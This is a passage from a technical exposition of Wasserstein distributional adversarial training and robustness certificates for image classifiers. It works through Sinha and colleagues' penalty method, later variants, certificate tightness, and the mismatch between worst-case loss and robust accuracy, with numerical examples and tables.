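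On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's median certified radius was about a hundredth of the median radius at which attacks succeeded. Some of that gap probably comes from the attack rather than the certificate, because they used Wong and colleagues' original attack, which was later corrected.

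## Wasserstein adversarial training

Sinha and colleagues penalize the attacker for how far it moves the data instead of capping that distance, which makes it possible to search for the worst change to each image separately. Under the right conditions, plain gradient ascent is guaranteed to find that change, whereas PGD has no such guarantee.

### From a budget to a price

Write ℓ(θ; z) for the loss of a network with parameters θ at a data point z, which is a picture together with its label. Let c(z, z₀) be the cost of moving z₀ to z, and let W_c be the Wasserstein distance measured in that cost. The worst-case expected loss for a budget ρ is then

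$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big]$$

Searching through all distributions looks hopeless, but for continuous losses and costs the problem has a dual, an equivalent problem with a single unknown number γ:

$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\big]\Big\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0) = \max_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z) - \gamma\, c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

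Here γ is the price per unit of transport cost, and φ_γ is the robust surrogate loss.

The dual is never lower than the worst-case expected loss. To see why, subtract γ times the transport cost from the attacker's expected loss and add γρ. An attacker within the budget has a transport cost of at most ρ, so this change never lowers the objective. Removing the budget limit can only raise the attacker's maximum further. The attacker can then move each data point z₀ independently to wherever ℓ − γc is highest, which gives γρ plus the average of φ_γ. This bound holds for every γ ≥ 0. It is harder to prove that the best γ makes the bound exact, which follows from a general duality theorem.

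A one-dimensional example shows the dual at work. Let the loss be ℓ(z) = z²/2, the data a single point z₀ = 1, and the cost (z − 1)². At γ = 2 the attacker maximises z²/2 − 2(z − 1)². The derivative, 4 − 3z, is zero at z = 4/3, where the surrogate loss is 8/9 − 2/9 = 2/3 and the transport cost is 1/9. Other prices give:

| γ | Worst point | Surrogate loss | Transport cost | Dual value for ρ = 1/9 |
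|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 25 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 10/9 | 5/9 | 1/81 | 1.11 |

With a budget of 1/9, the attacker can move the point by 1/3, to 4/3, where the loss is 8/9, or about 0.89. The dual equals this value at γ = 2 and is higher at every other γ. At γ = 1/2 or below, the surrogate loss is infinite, because the loss grows faster than the penalty for moving the point as the attacker moves it further away.

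To train for a chosen ρ, one would have to keep finding the best γ as the network changes. Sinha and colleagues instead fix γ at the start. The term γρ is then a constant that training can ignore, and the objective is simply the average surrogate loss:

$$\min_\theta\; F(\theta), \qquad F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim P}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\big]$$

The drawback is that the user no longer chooses the budget. It is whatever the worst points turn out to cost on average, and one has to measure it after training. (The resulting certificate covers other budgets too, but it is tightest at this one.)

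### The algorithm

With squared straight-line distance as the cost, training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a picture x with label y from the training data.
2. Start at x̂ = x and climb the penalised loss by repeating the update x̂ ← x̂ + η(∇ₓℓ(θ; x̂, y) − 2γ(x̂ − x)). Sinha and colleagues used 15 repetitions.
3. Hold x̂ fixed and make an ordinary training update on it, θ ← θ − α∇_θℓ(θ; x̂, y).

In step 2, the first term pushes the picture towards higher loss and the second pulls it back towards the original, harder the further it has moved. PGD has no such pull. It moves freely until the projection stops it at ε. Under the penalty, the picture comes to rest where the two forces balance:

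$$\hat x - x = \frac{\nabla_x \ell(\theta;\hat x,y)}{2\gamma}$$

Pictures with a steeper loss therefore move farther. In the example, the slope at 4/3 is 4/3, and dividing it by 2γ = 4 gives the displacement of 1/3. In this way the pictures still share one budget, even though the program handles each one separately.

Step 3 can ignore how a change in θ affects which x̂ is worst. Since x̂ maximizes a smooth objective, a small shift in x̂ doesn't change the objective's value to first order. The gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to θ is therefore the gradient of the ordinary loss at x̂, with x̂ held fixed.

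Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training methods of the time.

### Why a smooth loss and a high price make the attack easy

The argument requires a smoothness constant L for the loss, meaning that the gradient ∇ₓℓ changes by at most L per unit of distance. (The Lipschitz constant in a margin certificate instead limits how fast the scores change.) The loss can then curve upwards by at most L in any direction.

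Subtracting the penalty γc reduces the curvature of the loss ℓ. A cost is 1-strongly convex if its upward curvature is at least 1 in every direction. For such a cost, the curvature of ℓ − γc is at most L − γ, which is negative if γ is above L. Squared distance has a curvature of 2, so the bound becomes L − 2γ and γ only has to exceed L/2. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) uses this second condition. In the one-dimensional example L is 1, which is why the surrogate loss became infinite at γ = 1/2.

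Above the threshold, the penalised loss is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, and gradient ascent closes a fixed share of the remaining distance at every step. At γ = 2 and a step size of 0.25, the example moves from 1 to 1.25, 1.313 and 1.328 towards the peak at 1.333, with each step removing three quarters of the remaining error.

A single peak also helps the outer training loop. As θ changes, the peak slides gradually instead of jumping to another hill, so F is smooth in θ. Sinha and colleagues used this to prove that training converges. If γ is above L for a 1-strongly convex cost, and the step size is a suitable constant that depends on the number of steps T, then

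$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8\,L_\phi\,\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L}\,e$$

Here Δ is how far F starts above its minimum, σ measures the noise from using one example at a time, L_φ is the smoothness constant of F in θ, and L_θz bounds how fast the gradient in θ changes as the input moves. The search in step 2 may fall short of the maximum by at most e.

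The left-hand side is the average squared slope of F during training. Training for 100 times as many steps makes the first term on the right ten times smaller, which is the usual rate for training neural networks without an attacker. A more accurate search reduces the second term, but more training does not. Both terms grow without limit as γ falls towards L, because the dome flattens and its peak becomes less stable.

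The theorem guarantees a point where F is nearly flat, though not necessarily its minimum. Ordinary training of deep networks has no better guarantee. Unusually, F contains the true worst case at every image rather than the best result of an attack.

### Why ReLU networks fall outside the theorem

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so its smoothness constant is infinite and no γ is high enough. For example, let ℓ(z) = ReLU(z), z₀ = −0.1 and γ = 2, with squared distance as the cost. The slope at z₀ is zero, so gradient ascent stays there, with a penalised loss of 0. The true peak is at z = 0.15, where the penalised loss is 0.15 − 2 × 0.25² = 0.025. Raising γ removes this false peak, but any starting point less than 1/(4γ) below zero still has one.

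Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative z with e^z − 1. Its slope rises continuously to 1 at zero. They compared ELU and ReLU networks on synthetic points in the plane, one class inside a ring and the other outside it. Trained with their method at γ = 2, a small ELU network learned a symmetrical boundary around the inner class, while the ReLU network's boundary was lopsided.

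Smooth units make L finite, but not small or easy to compute. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that even the ordinary Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard to compute, and that loose bounds for AlexNet, an early image classifier, reach about a million. Bounding the curvature is generally at least as hard. An enormous γ would be safe, but the displacement is the gradient divided by 2γ, so the attack would barely change the images and training would be almost the same as ordinary training. With a γ low enough for a strong attacker, the penalised loss has many peaks, and the method becomes a heuristic like PGD. This seems to limit the theory to weak attackers, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledged.

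### The original experiments

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ELUs in five ways: ordinary training, their own method, and adversarial training with single-step attacks, repeated single-step attacks and PGD. They set the penalty γ to about 0.37, at which the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. To make the comparison fair, they gave the three rival methods an ℓ2 limit equal to the root-mean-square distance by which their own method had moved the images.

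All five networks had at least 99% accuracy on unmodified images. Under PGD attacks in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, all the adversarially trained networks had lower error than the ordinary one, and the penalty method had the lowest. Its loss also changed least around the test images. When the attack was strong enough to change its predictions, the altered digits tended to look like the digits the network mistook them for.

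The advantage shrank with larger attacks. When the researchers halved γ to about 0.18, more than 10% of the images lacked strong concavity and the differences between the methods became harder to see. They also compared their network with ones trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The methods performed about equally well with a small training budget, but with a large one the penalty method did better on unmodified images and against imperceptible attacks, and worse against large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm.

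Some of that loss is probably due to the choice of cost, since training with squared ℓ2 distance prepares a network for a different attack. Squared ℓ∞ distance would match the attack, but it depends only on the pixel that changes most, so it doesn't bend the surface downwards in every direction, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Sinha and colleagues tried a heuristic for this cost and saw similar trends. All these attacks used 15 steps and predate AutoAttack, so the results may well overstate the robustness of every network in the comparison.

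They also tried the idea on cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The program learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward each action is likely to bring in each state. In the robust version, each update replaced the next state with a nearby one that had a lower reward, again at a price per unit of distance. The table shows how many steps the pole stayed up, on average over 1,000 trials that ended after 400 steps at most:

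| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both programs scored 400 with a lighter pole, a longer pole or weaker gravity. These results are more striking than the MNIST ones, and they involve a real change of conditions instead of an attack. But the only comparison was with ordinary training, so they don't show that the Wasserstein penalty works better than other ways of adding disturbances.

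### Learning the price during training

The penalty method did not scale well. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, retested it on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255:

| γ | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.9% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 32.6% |
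| 0.5 | 83.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.25 | 79.4% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| 0.05 | 65.0% | 43.4% |

Ordinary PGD training gave 86.4% and 42.5%, so no setting matched it on both measures. On MNIST, with a larger network than the original, the penalty method had only 4.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, compared with 88.9% for PGD training. This test was hard for a method that trains against ℓ2 changes, and Bui and colleagues got results similar to the original ones with the original network. Still, the method had not become a practical replacement for PGD training.

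Their own approach puts three existing methods into one Wasserstein form. PGD training raises the loss on the changed image. TRADES penalises the difference between the network's outputs on the original and changed images. MART does the same but gives more weight to images on which the network is unsure. To cover all three, Bui and colleagues describe each data point as a triple of an image that the attacker may change, a fixed copy of it, and the label, so that the loss can compare the two images.

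They also use a cost that equals the distance up to ε and is infinite beyond it. With this cost, as with a W∞ ball, the Wasserstein problem becomes the ordinary pointwise problem, and PGD training, TRADES and MART are special cases.

The new versions soften this wall. Beyond ε, the cost rises steeply but stays finite, so a picture may go a little further if the gain is large. They also adjust the price after every batch:

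$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta_\gamma\big(\varepsilon - \text{average cost in the batch}\big)$$

The penalty falls if the attack has used less than the budget, so the next attack can go further, and rises if the attack has exceeded it. This restores the budget that Sinha and colleagues gave up.

The gains were consistent but mostly small. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.1% to 53.0% for PGD training and from 53.8% to 54.5% for TRADES. The differences were much bigger under larger attacks on MNIST. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, beyond the 0.3 used in training, TRADES had 0.6% accuracy and its new version had 94.5%. The 94.5% was measured only against PGD, so a stronger attack might lower it a lot.

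A larger ε does not seem to explain the gains. The typical largest pixel change grew from 0.031 to 0.034 by the end of training. Ordinary PGD training with ε = 0.034 improved accuracy by an average of 0.75 percentage points across six attack sizes, compared with 3.1 points for the new version.

It is less clear that the Wasserstein ball explains them. On CIFAR-10, the program penalizes changes to the images by ℓ2 distance but measures the budget in ℓ∞ distance, so the training no longer corresponds to any one ball. In a small synthetic test, the learned penalty weight also fell to zero from every starting value. At zero, only the number and size of the attack steps limit how far the images move.

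### Fixing the budget with a first-order expansion

A more direct way to keep the budget is to work out approximately how the attacker should divide it. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, do this with a first-order expansion, which Bai and colleagues had already used in 2023 to build distributional attacks. For ℓ∞ changes to images and a W₂ ball of small radius ε, the worst-case expected loss is approximately

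$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \varepsilon\,\Upsilon, \qquad \Upsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1^2}$$

and the attacker reaches it by changing every pixel of an image by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1}{\Upsilon}$$

in the direction that raises the loss. The approximation only requires a Lipschitz loss, so it does not need the smooth gradients of the penalty method.

Suppose two images have gradient norms of 1 and 7. Then Υ = √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, and the images move by 0.2ε and 1.4ε. The mean squared distance is (0.04 + 1.96)ε²/2 = ε², so the attacker uses exactly the whole budget. The average loss rises by (0.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 7)ε/2 = 5ε, compared with 4ε if both images moved by ε.

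Υ depends on the whole training set and changes after every update. Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random tenth of the data for each batch, then set the batch's budget in proportion to its gradients. In the example, a batch containing only the second image would get a budget of 1.4ε. A 20-step attack uses this budget within the batch. Across five networks, this approximate attack was weaker than the full attack, leaving accuracy up to 7 percentage points higher.

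The attack increases a loss called ReDLR, which is based on the score margin and is constant once the network misclassifies an image. The attack therefore doesn't use its budget on images that are already misclassified. The network's updates use cross-entropy in a TRADES-style objective, because ReDLR gives no gradient on misclassified images, which most need correcting.

Training from scratch in this way would take a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection and ranking of robust models. They either reset the last layer and trained only that, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. Fine-tuning lasted at most 20 passes through 40,000 of the original training images, with another 10,000 for choosing the best pass. These are the accuracies before and after, with ε = 8/255 and 20-step attacks:

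| Network and its original training data | Unmodified images | Pointwise attack | W₂ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 84.9% → 83.7% | 57.1% → 60.0% | 43.0% → 50.5% |
| 2024, CIFAR-10 only | 86.5% → 85.4% | 60.1% → 62.1% | 43.8% → 53.4% |
| 2020, with extra photographs | 89.5% → 85.9% | 66.4% → 63.4% | 51.0% → 52.1% |
| 2023, 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.2% → 88.9% | 70.9% → 68.7% | 53.2% → 58.0% |
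| 2023, 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.4% → 91.5% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 52.1% → 55.9% |

Accuracy under the W₂ attack rose by between 1 and 10 percentage points for all five networks, but all five lost accuracy on unmodified images. Robustness to pointwise attacks improved for the two networks previously trained only on CIFAR-10 and declined for the other three. Since those three had been trained on far more data than the fine-tuning used, Bai and colleagues suggest training from scratch on both kinds of attack together. The table shows the best of eight settings for each network, which may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

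The figures for the W₂ attack are also upper bounds, and probably loose ones, because the attack sends all of an image's mass to one place. Le and colleagues applied the same kind of attack to another CIFAR-10 network, an 18-layer ResNet, but let it divide the mass optimally among the points it had found. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 31.4%, and with their own search for nearby errors it fell to 25.2%. Nobody has yet shown how much of the improvement from fine-tuning would remain under such an attack.

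### Searching better when the price is low

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also fix the penalty on transport cost, but accept that a useful penalty leaves the attacker's objective with many peaks. They start by noting that searching separately for each point can incur more transport cost than necessary. In a two-dimensional example with two peaks, gradient ascent moved (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping the destinations gives the same final points, and hence the same total loss, but reduces the total squared distance to 28.0, so the original plan was not optimal.

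One of their remedies alternates gradient ascent with a reassignment, in which each image takes the best changed image that any search in the batch has found. The other trains a second network to produce all the changes, with a design that rules out wasteful swaps. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5:

| Training method | Unmodified images | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
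|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | not given |
| Fixed price, separate searches | 90.1% | 48.9% | 1,320 s |
| PGD training with a fixed limit | 90.1% | 50.3% | 659 s |
| Fixed price, reassignment | 91.4% | 54.5% | 3,612 s |
| Fixed price, second network | 91.4% | 57.7% | 4,037 s |

The original approach again did slightly worse than PGD training and took twice as long. The new searches did better than both, on unmodified images as well as under attack. But avoiding waste may not explain the improvement. The separate searches wasted only about 0.0008 in squared distance, compared with 0.25 for the square of the attack limit. The reassignment method also took nearly three times as long to train, so extra searching may account for some of its gain.

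### A lower worst-case loss can mean more errors

Better searches cannot fix a mismatch between the loss and the errors it stands for. Le and colleagues proved that a network with a lower worst-case cross-entropy can make far more errors under attack. Suppose, with two classes, network A gives the correct class a probability of 51% wherever the attacker can move an image. It never makes a mistake, and its loss is always 0.67. Network B is almost certain of the right answer on the original images, but the attacker can push 90% of them just across the boundary, where the correct class has a probability of 49.9% and the loss is 0.695. If the attacker cannot raise the loss further, B's worst average loss is about 0.63. Training would therefore select B, even though the attacker can make it misclassify 90% of the images.

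A loss always ranks networks by their robust accuracy only if it has one fixed value for correct answers and a higher one for errors (the values may differ between labels, as long as the gap is the same). Such a loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Other losses can misrank trained networks as well as invented examples. Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks where, under their attack, the network with the lower cross-entropy made more errors.

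## What the Wasserstein certificate guarantees

The average that Wasserstein adversarial training minimises is also the main part of a certificate. Let P be the distribution that the data come from, and let z₁, …, zₙ be training examples drawn from it. Sinha and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

$$\max_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;z)\big] \;\le\; \gamma\rho \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i) \;+\; S_n(t)$$

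The left-hand side is the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball around P, which nobody can compute directly. The first term on the right is the penalty γ multiplied by the ball's radius ρ, which limits how far the attacker can shift the distribution. The second is the average robust surrogate loss, computed by searching for the worst change to each training example. The third, S_n(t), is a statistical error term that allows for an unrepresentative training set. Setting t = 7 makes the bound hold with probability 99.9%.

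The theorem assumes that the loss never exceeds some number M. Cross-entropy can grow without limit in general, but not if the pixels stay within their valid range and the network is continuous. The bound then holds simultaneously for every network, Wasserstein radius and penalty weight, so a user can train with one penalty weight and certify with another.

### Where the bound is exact

The earlier one-dimensional example shows how much the first two terms overshoot. The loss was z²/2, the data a single point at 1, and the cost (z − 1)². Since the data are known exactly, there is no statistical error. At γ = 2 the surrogate loss is 2/3, so the certificate for a budget ρ is 2ρ + 2/3. The attacker can move the point by √ρ, which gives a true worst-case loss of (1 + √ρ)²/2:

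| Budget ρ | Certificate at γ = 2 | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 1/9 | 2/9 + 2/3 = 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 1.167 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 2.667 | 2 |

The certificate is a straight line in ρ with slope γ, while the true worst-case loss is a curve that bends downwards. At γ = 2, the line touches the curve at ρ = 1/9, which is the transport cost of moving the point from 1 to its worst-case position, 4/3.

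The same happens with any data set. Each surrogate loss is the loss at the worst point minus γ times the cost of getting there. If ρ equals the average of those costs, adding γρ cancels the subtraction and leaves the average loss at the worst points. An attacker with budget ρ can cause this loss, so no valid bound could be lower.

At other budgets, a different penalty gives a tighter certificate. For ρ = 1/4, the best penalty is 1.5, where the surrogate loss is 0.75 and the certificate is 0.375 + 0.75 = 1.125, the exact value. But each new penalty requires a new search over all the data, and the result of that search is harder to trust when the penalty is lower.

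### Certifying on training data and on test data

For a network with d parameters, the statistical error has the form

$$S_n(t) = b_1\sqrt{\frac{d\,(L R + M_0)}{n}} \;+\; b_2\,(L R + M_0)\sqrt{\frac{t}{n}}$$

R is the diameter of the region allowed for the parameters, L bounds how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and M₀ bounds the loss at one reference setting of the parameters. The theorem does not specify values for the constants b₁ and b₂.

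The second part is ordinary sampling error. The first is much larger, because training picks the network after seeing the examples. A network could do well on those examples by luck, and the more networks training can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that does. With a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(d/n) is 4.1 before multiplying by the other factors. For comparison, a two-class classifier that always answers 50–50 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.05 would take 400 million images.

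Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that the bound may be too large to be useful where security is critical. Their plots omit the statistical error and compare the bound's first two terms, computed on training data, with the worst-case loss on test data. For both the synthetic data and MNIST, the certificate lies above this loss and comes close to it near the budget reached in training.

This is good evidence that the surrogate loss carries over to new images. It is weaker evidence that the certificate is valid, because the test curve comes from the same kind of search as the certificate. If the search missed the worst changes, both curves would be too low.

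One can avoid the statistical error by centring the ball on a set of test examples instead. For m test examples,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{c(z,z_j)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z) \;\le\; \max_{Q:\,W_c(P_{\text{test}},Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_j)$$

The left-hand side is the average loss under a pointwise attack that may move each image by up to √ρ (if the cost is squared distance), so the certificate covers such attacks too. If the network's own predictions replace the true labels, the bound measures how stable the predictions are, not whether they are right.

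The test-set version of the certificate covers only the empirical distribution of the m test images and the distributions in a Wasserstein ball around it. A second test set from the same source would almost certainly lie outside that ball.

Extending the result to the source distribution is cheap, though, if the test images played no part in choosing the network or the price. Each surrogate loss then lies between 0 and M and is independent of the others. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, adds only

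$$M\sqrt{\frac{t}{2m}}$$

which is about 0.019M for 10,000 images and t = 7. The number of parameters has dropped out, because this bound concerns one fixed network instead of every network that training might have chosen.

### When the search misses the worst change

Both versions of the certificate need the true maximum in each surrogate loss. If the search stops at a lower point, the surrogate loss is too low, and the computed bound may fall below the loss that an attacker can cause. An ordinary attack errs in the same direction, whereas most certificates overestimate the worst-case loss.

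The earlier ReLU example, with a data point at −0.1 and a penalty of 2, produces a false certificate because gradient ascent stays at the starting point and gives a surrogate loss of 0. At a budget of 1/16, the bound is then 2/16 + 0 = 0.125, but the attacker can move the point by 0.25, to 0.15, where the loss is 0.15. The true surrogate loss is 0.025, which would have given a bound of exactly 0.15.

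The search can stop a little early without invalidating the certificate if the penalised loss is strongly concave, with a known downward curvature of at least μ everywhere. If the remaining slope is g, the current value is at most g²/(2μ) below the peak, so adding that amount gives an upper bound on the peak. In the first example, μ is 3. After one step, at z = 1.25, the slope is 0.25 and the penalised loss is 0.6563. Adding 0.25²/6 = 0.0104 gives 0.6667, the true surrogate loss.

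Strong concavity is much harder to establish. Sinha and colleagues suggested checking it approximately by computing the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at each training example. On MNIST, strong concavity failed for 2% of images at the original penalty on the size of the change, and for over 10% at half that penalty. For those images, the search is not guaranteed to find the worst change.

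Even for the examples that pass, a Hessian describes the curvature only at the point where someone computed it. Suppose that the loss is

$$\ell(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(z-1)}}$$

which is almost zero near z = 0 and climbs steeply towards 1 around z = 1. Let the data point be 0, the cost z² and the price 0.5. At the data point the penalised loss has a curvature of −1, so it passes the check. Gradient ascent stays there and reports a surrogate loss of about 0. Yet at z = 1.14 the penalised loss is 0.94 − 0.65 = 0.29. For a budget of 1.3, the claimed bound would be 0.65, while the attacker can raise the loss to 0.94. A confident network with a sharp decision boundary some distance away could easily have a loss of this shape.

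A valid certificate therefore needs a proved limit on the curvature at every input the attacker might choose, and for deep networks, certificates based on the known limits cover only very weak attacks. The theorem is sound, but the numbers computed with it for image classifiers are only estimates without a proof that the search for the worst-case attack succeeded.

### From average loss to accuracy

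The certificate bounds a loss, but users usually care about errors. With cross-entropy there is a simple conversion, because every error has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693. For any distribution Q, then, ln 2 times the share of errors is at most the average loss, and

$$\text{worst-case error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{certificate}}{\ln 2}$$

A certificate of 0.05 guarantees an error of at most 7.2% anywhere in the ball, and one of 0.2 guarantees at most 29%. Above 0.69, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless.

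The conversion from loss to error rate is exact only if every error has a loss of ln 2 and every correct answer has a loss of zero. It is loose for networks with low confidence. For example, a network that always gives the correct class a probability of 60% makes no errors, but its loss is 0.51, so the upper bound on its error rate is 74%.

It is also pessimistic about very confident errors, since a loss of 10 counts as more than 14 errors. This second problem has an easy remedy, which is to replace every surrogate loss above ln 2 by ln 2:

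$$\text{worst-case error} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\Big(\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min\{\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_j),\,\ln 2\}\Big)$$

Capping each image's surrogate loss at ln 2 still gives a valid bound, because capping the loss itself at ln 2 leaves it at ln 2 on every error, and the surrogate of the capped loss exceeds neither ln 2 nor the original surrogate. Suppose that one image in a hundred has a surrogate loss of 10 and the rest have 0.01. Ignoring the γρ term, capping lowers the bound on the error from 15.9% to 2.4%.

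The cap also handles images for which nobody can prove that the search succeeded. Each can count as ln 2, as if the attacker had won. If these images make up 2% of the test set, this adds at most two percentage points to the bound, though every other image still needs a proof of concavity. With the cap, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 1.9 percentage points for a test set of 10,000 images.

The certificate does not guarantee any particular prediction. An error bound of 7.2% does not show which images the attacker can cause to be misclassified, and a distributional attacker will pick the easiest. The surrogate loss for a single image z₀ does limit the loss at any changed image z to at most φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γc(z, z₀), but the certificate averages these surrogate losses, and the average does not show whether a given image is safe.

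### Why a lower worst-case loss can belong to a worse network

The mismatch that Le and colleagues found between worst-case loss and robust accuracy can be almost total. Their theorem applies to any loss for which

$$\text{lowest loss of a correct answer} \;<\; \text{lowest loss of an error} \;\le\; \text{highest loss of a correct answer}$$

where "lowest" and "highest" include values that the loss approaches but never reaches. Cross-entropy with K classes qualifies, because the three values are 0, ln 2 and ln K. With ten classes, a correct answer can have a loss of almost ln 10, or 2.3, if the correct class gets barely more than 10% and the others share the rest equally. Hinge loss and the score-ratio loss used in AutoAttack also qualify.

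For any such loss, any positive radius and any Wasserstein order p from 1 to infinity, there is a data set on which a classifier that makes no errors anywhere in the ball has a higher worst-case loss than another classifier whose worst-case error is as close to 100% as one likes.

The construction for W₂ uses a single data point. The fragile classifier gives the correct class a probability of almost 1 everywhere except at one point, 1.005ε from the data point, where the correct class ties with another and the loss is ln 2. The attacker can move 99% of the mass there, since 0.99 × (1.005ε)² is just under ε². The worst-case error is therefore 99% (a tie counts as an error), and the worst-case loss is 0.99 × 0.693 = 0.686. The robust classifier gives the correct class 20% and each of the nine others 8.9% at every input, so it never makes an error, although its loss is 1.61 everywhere.

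For p = ∞, the data set has two points, and the attacker can reach the bad spot only from the one that carries almost all the mass. Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to a W∞ ball, so it has the same weakness.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. The data set is chosen to suit the argument, and the classifiers can be any functions that assign scores, including ones that training would never produce. The mismatch can also occur without an attacker, since Le and colleagues showed that a loss always ranks classifiers by robust accuracy if and only if it always ranks them by ordinary accuracy.

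The complete reversal, with 0% error for one network and 100% for the other, came from a data set consisting of a single hand-picked image. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the reported reversal between trained networks was less extreme and involved one of the eight networks compared with an 18-layer ResNet.

The ln 2 bound still holds because it bounds a network's error using only that network's own loss. It gives 0.686/0.693 = 99% for the fragile classifier, which matches its actual error. The bound exceeds 100% for the robust classifier, so it is uninformative there, since no error rate can be higher than 100%.

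The bound also limits how much robustness we can lose by choosing the network with the lower certificate. If both certificates are at most 0.05, neither network's worst-case error can exceed 7.2%, so the wrong choice raises that error by at most 7.2 percentage points. The network with the lower certificate can have a much higher worst-case error only if both certificates are close to or above 0.69. A low certificate is therefore good evidence of robustness, but a high certificate isn't good evidence of vulnerability, since it may only reflect low-confidence predictions.

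### Smoothing the loss with noise

Later work has tried to relax the premises, starting with smoothness. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, gives a smooth loss even for a ReLU network. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, considered the average loss over copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

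$$\hat\ell(\theta;x) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell(\theta;x+u)\big]$$

If the original loss lies between 0 and M, the gradient of this average changes by at most 2M/σ² per unit of distance. When the penalty is a multiple of squared distance, any multiplier above M/σ² makes the penalised loss strongly concave everywhere. This is proved for all inputs rather than checked at data points, and the proof does not require knowing the network's weights.

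However, the certificate covers only small attacks. The slope of the averaged loss is at most about 0.8M/σ, and the worst-case image moves by the slope divided by 2γ, which is less than 0.4σ when γ is above M/σ². A program also has to estimate the average from random samples, so a rigorous certificate would need to allow for sampling error in every surrogate loss.

Yang and colleagues' own bound has the usual form of γρ plus an average surrogate loss, but it counts the noise as part of the attacker's transport cost, which makes ρ hard to compare with other budgets. On average, noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31. An attack that moves every image by 0.5 adds only 0.25 to that. With squared distance as the transport cost, their bound at a budget of ρ equals the ordinary bound for the averaged loss at a budget of ρ − 31.

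This weakens their claim that a smoothed classifier has a tighter certificate than the network it is built from. They proved that the smoothed classifier's worst-case loss is no higher than the original network's at the same ρ. But the noise uses up part of ρ for the attacker on the smoothed classifier, while the attacker on the original network can use all of it for harmful changes, so the comparison doesn't show that smoothing helps against equally strong attackers. Applying Sinha and colleagues' bound directly to the averaged loss avoids this problem and keeps the benefit of smoothness.

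A bound on the average loss over noisy copies also gives a weaker accuracy guarantee when the classifier predicts by a vote over those copies. If the vote is wrong, the correct class has at most half the votes, so at least half of the noisy copies are misclassified. The average loss is then at least half of ln 2, which doubles the bound on the error. A certificate of 0.05 guarantees a worst-case error of at most 14.4%, instead of 7.2%.

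### Bounding how fast the loss can grow

A different approach does without the price γ and the smoothness condition. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, starts from the largest increase in loss that moving any one data point by a distance t can cause:

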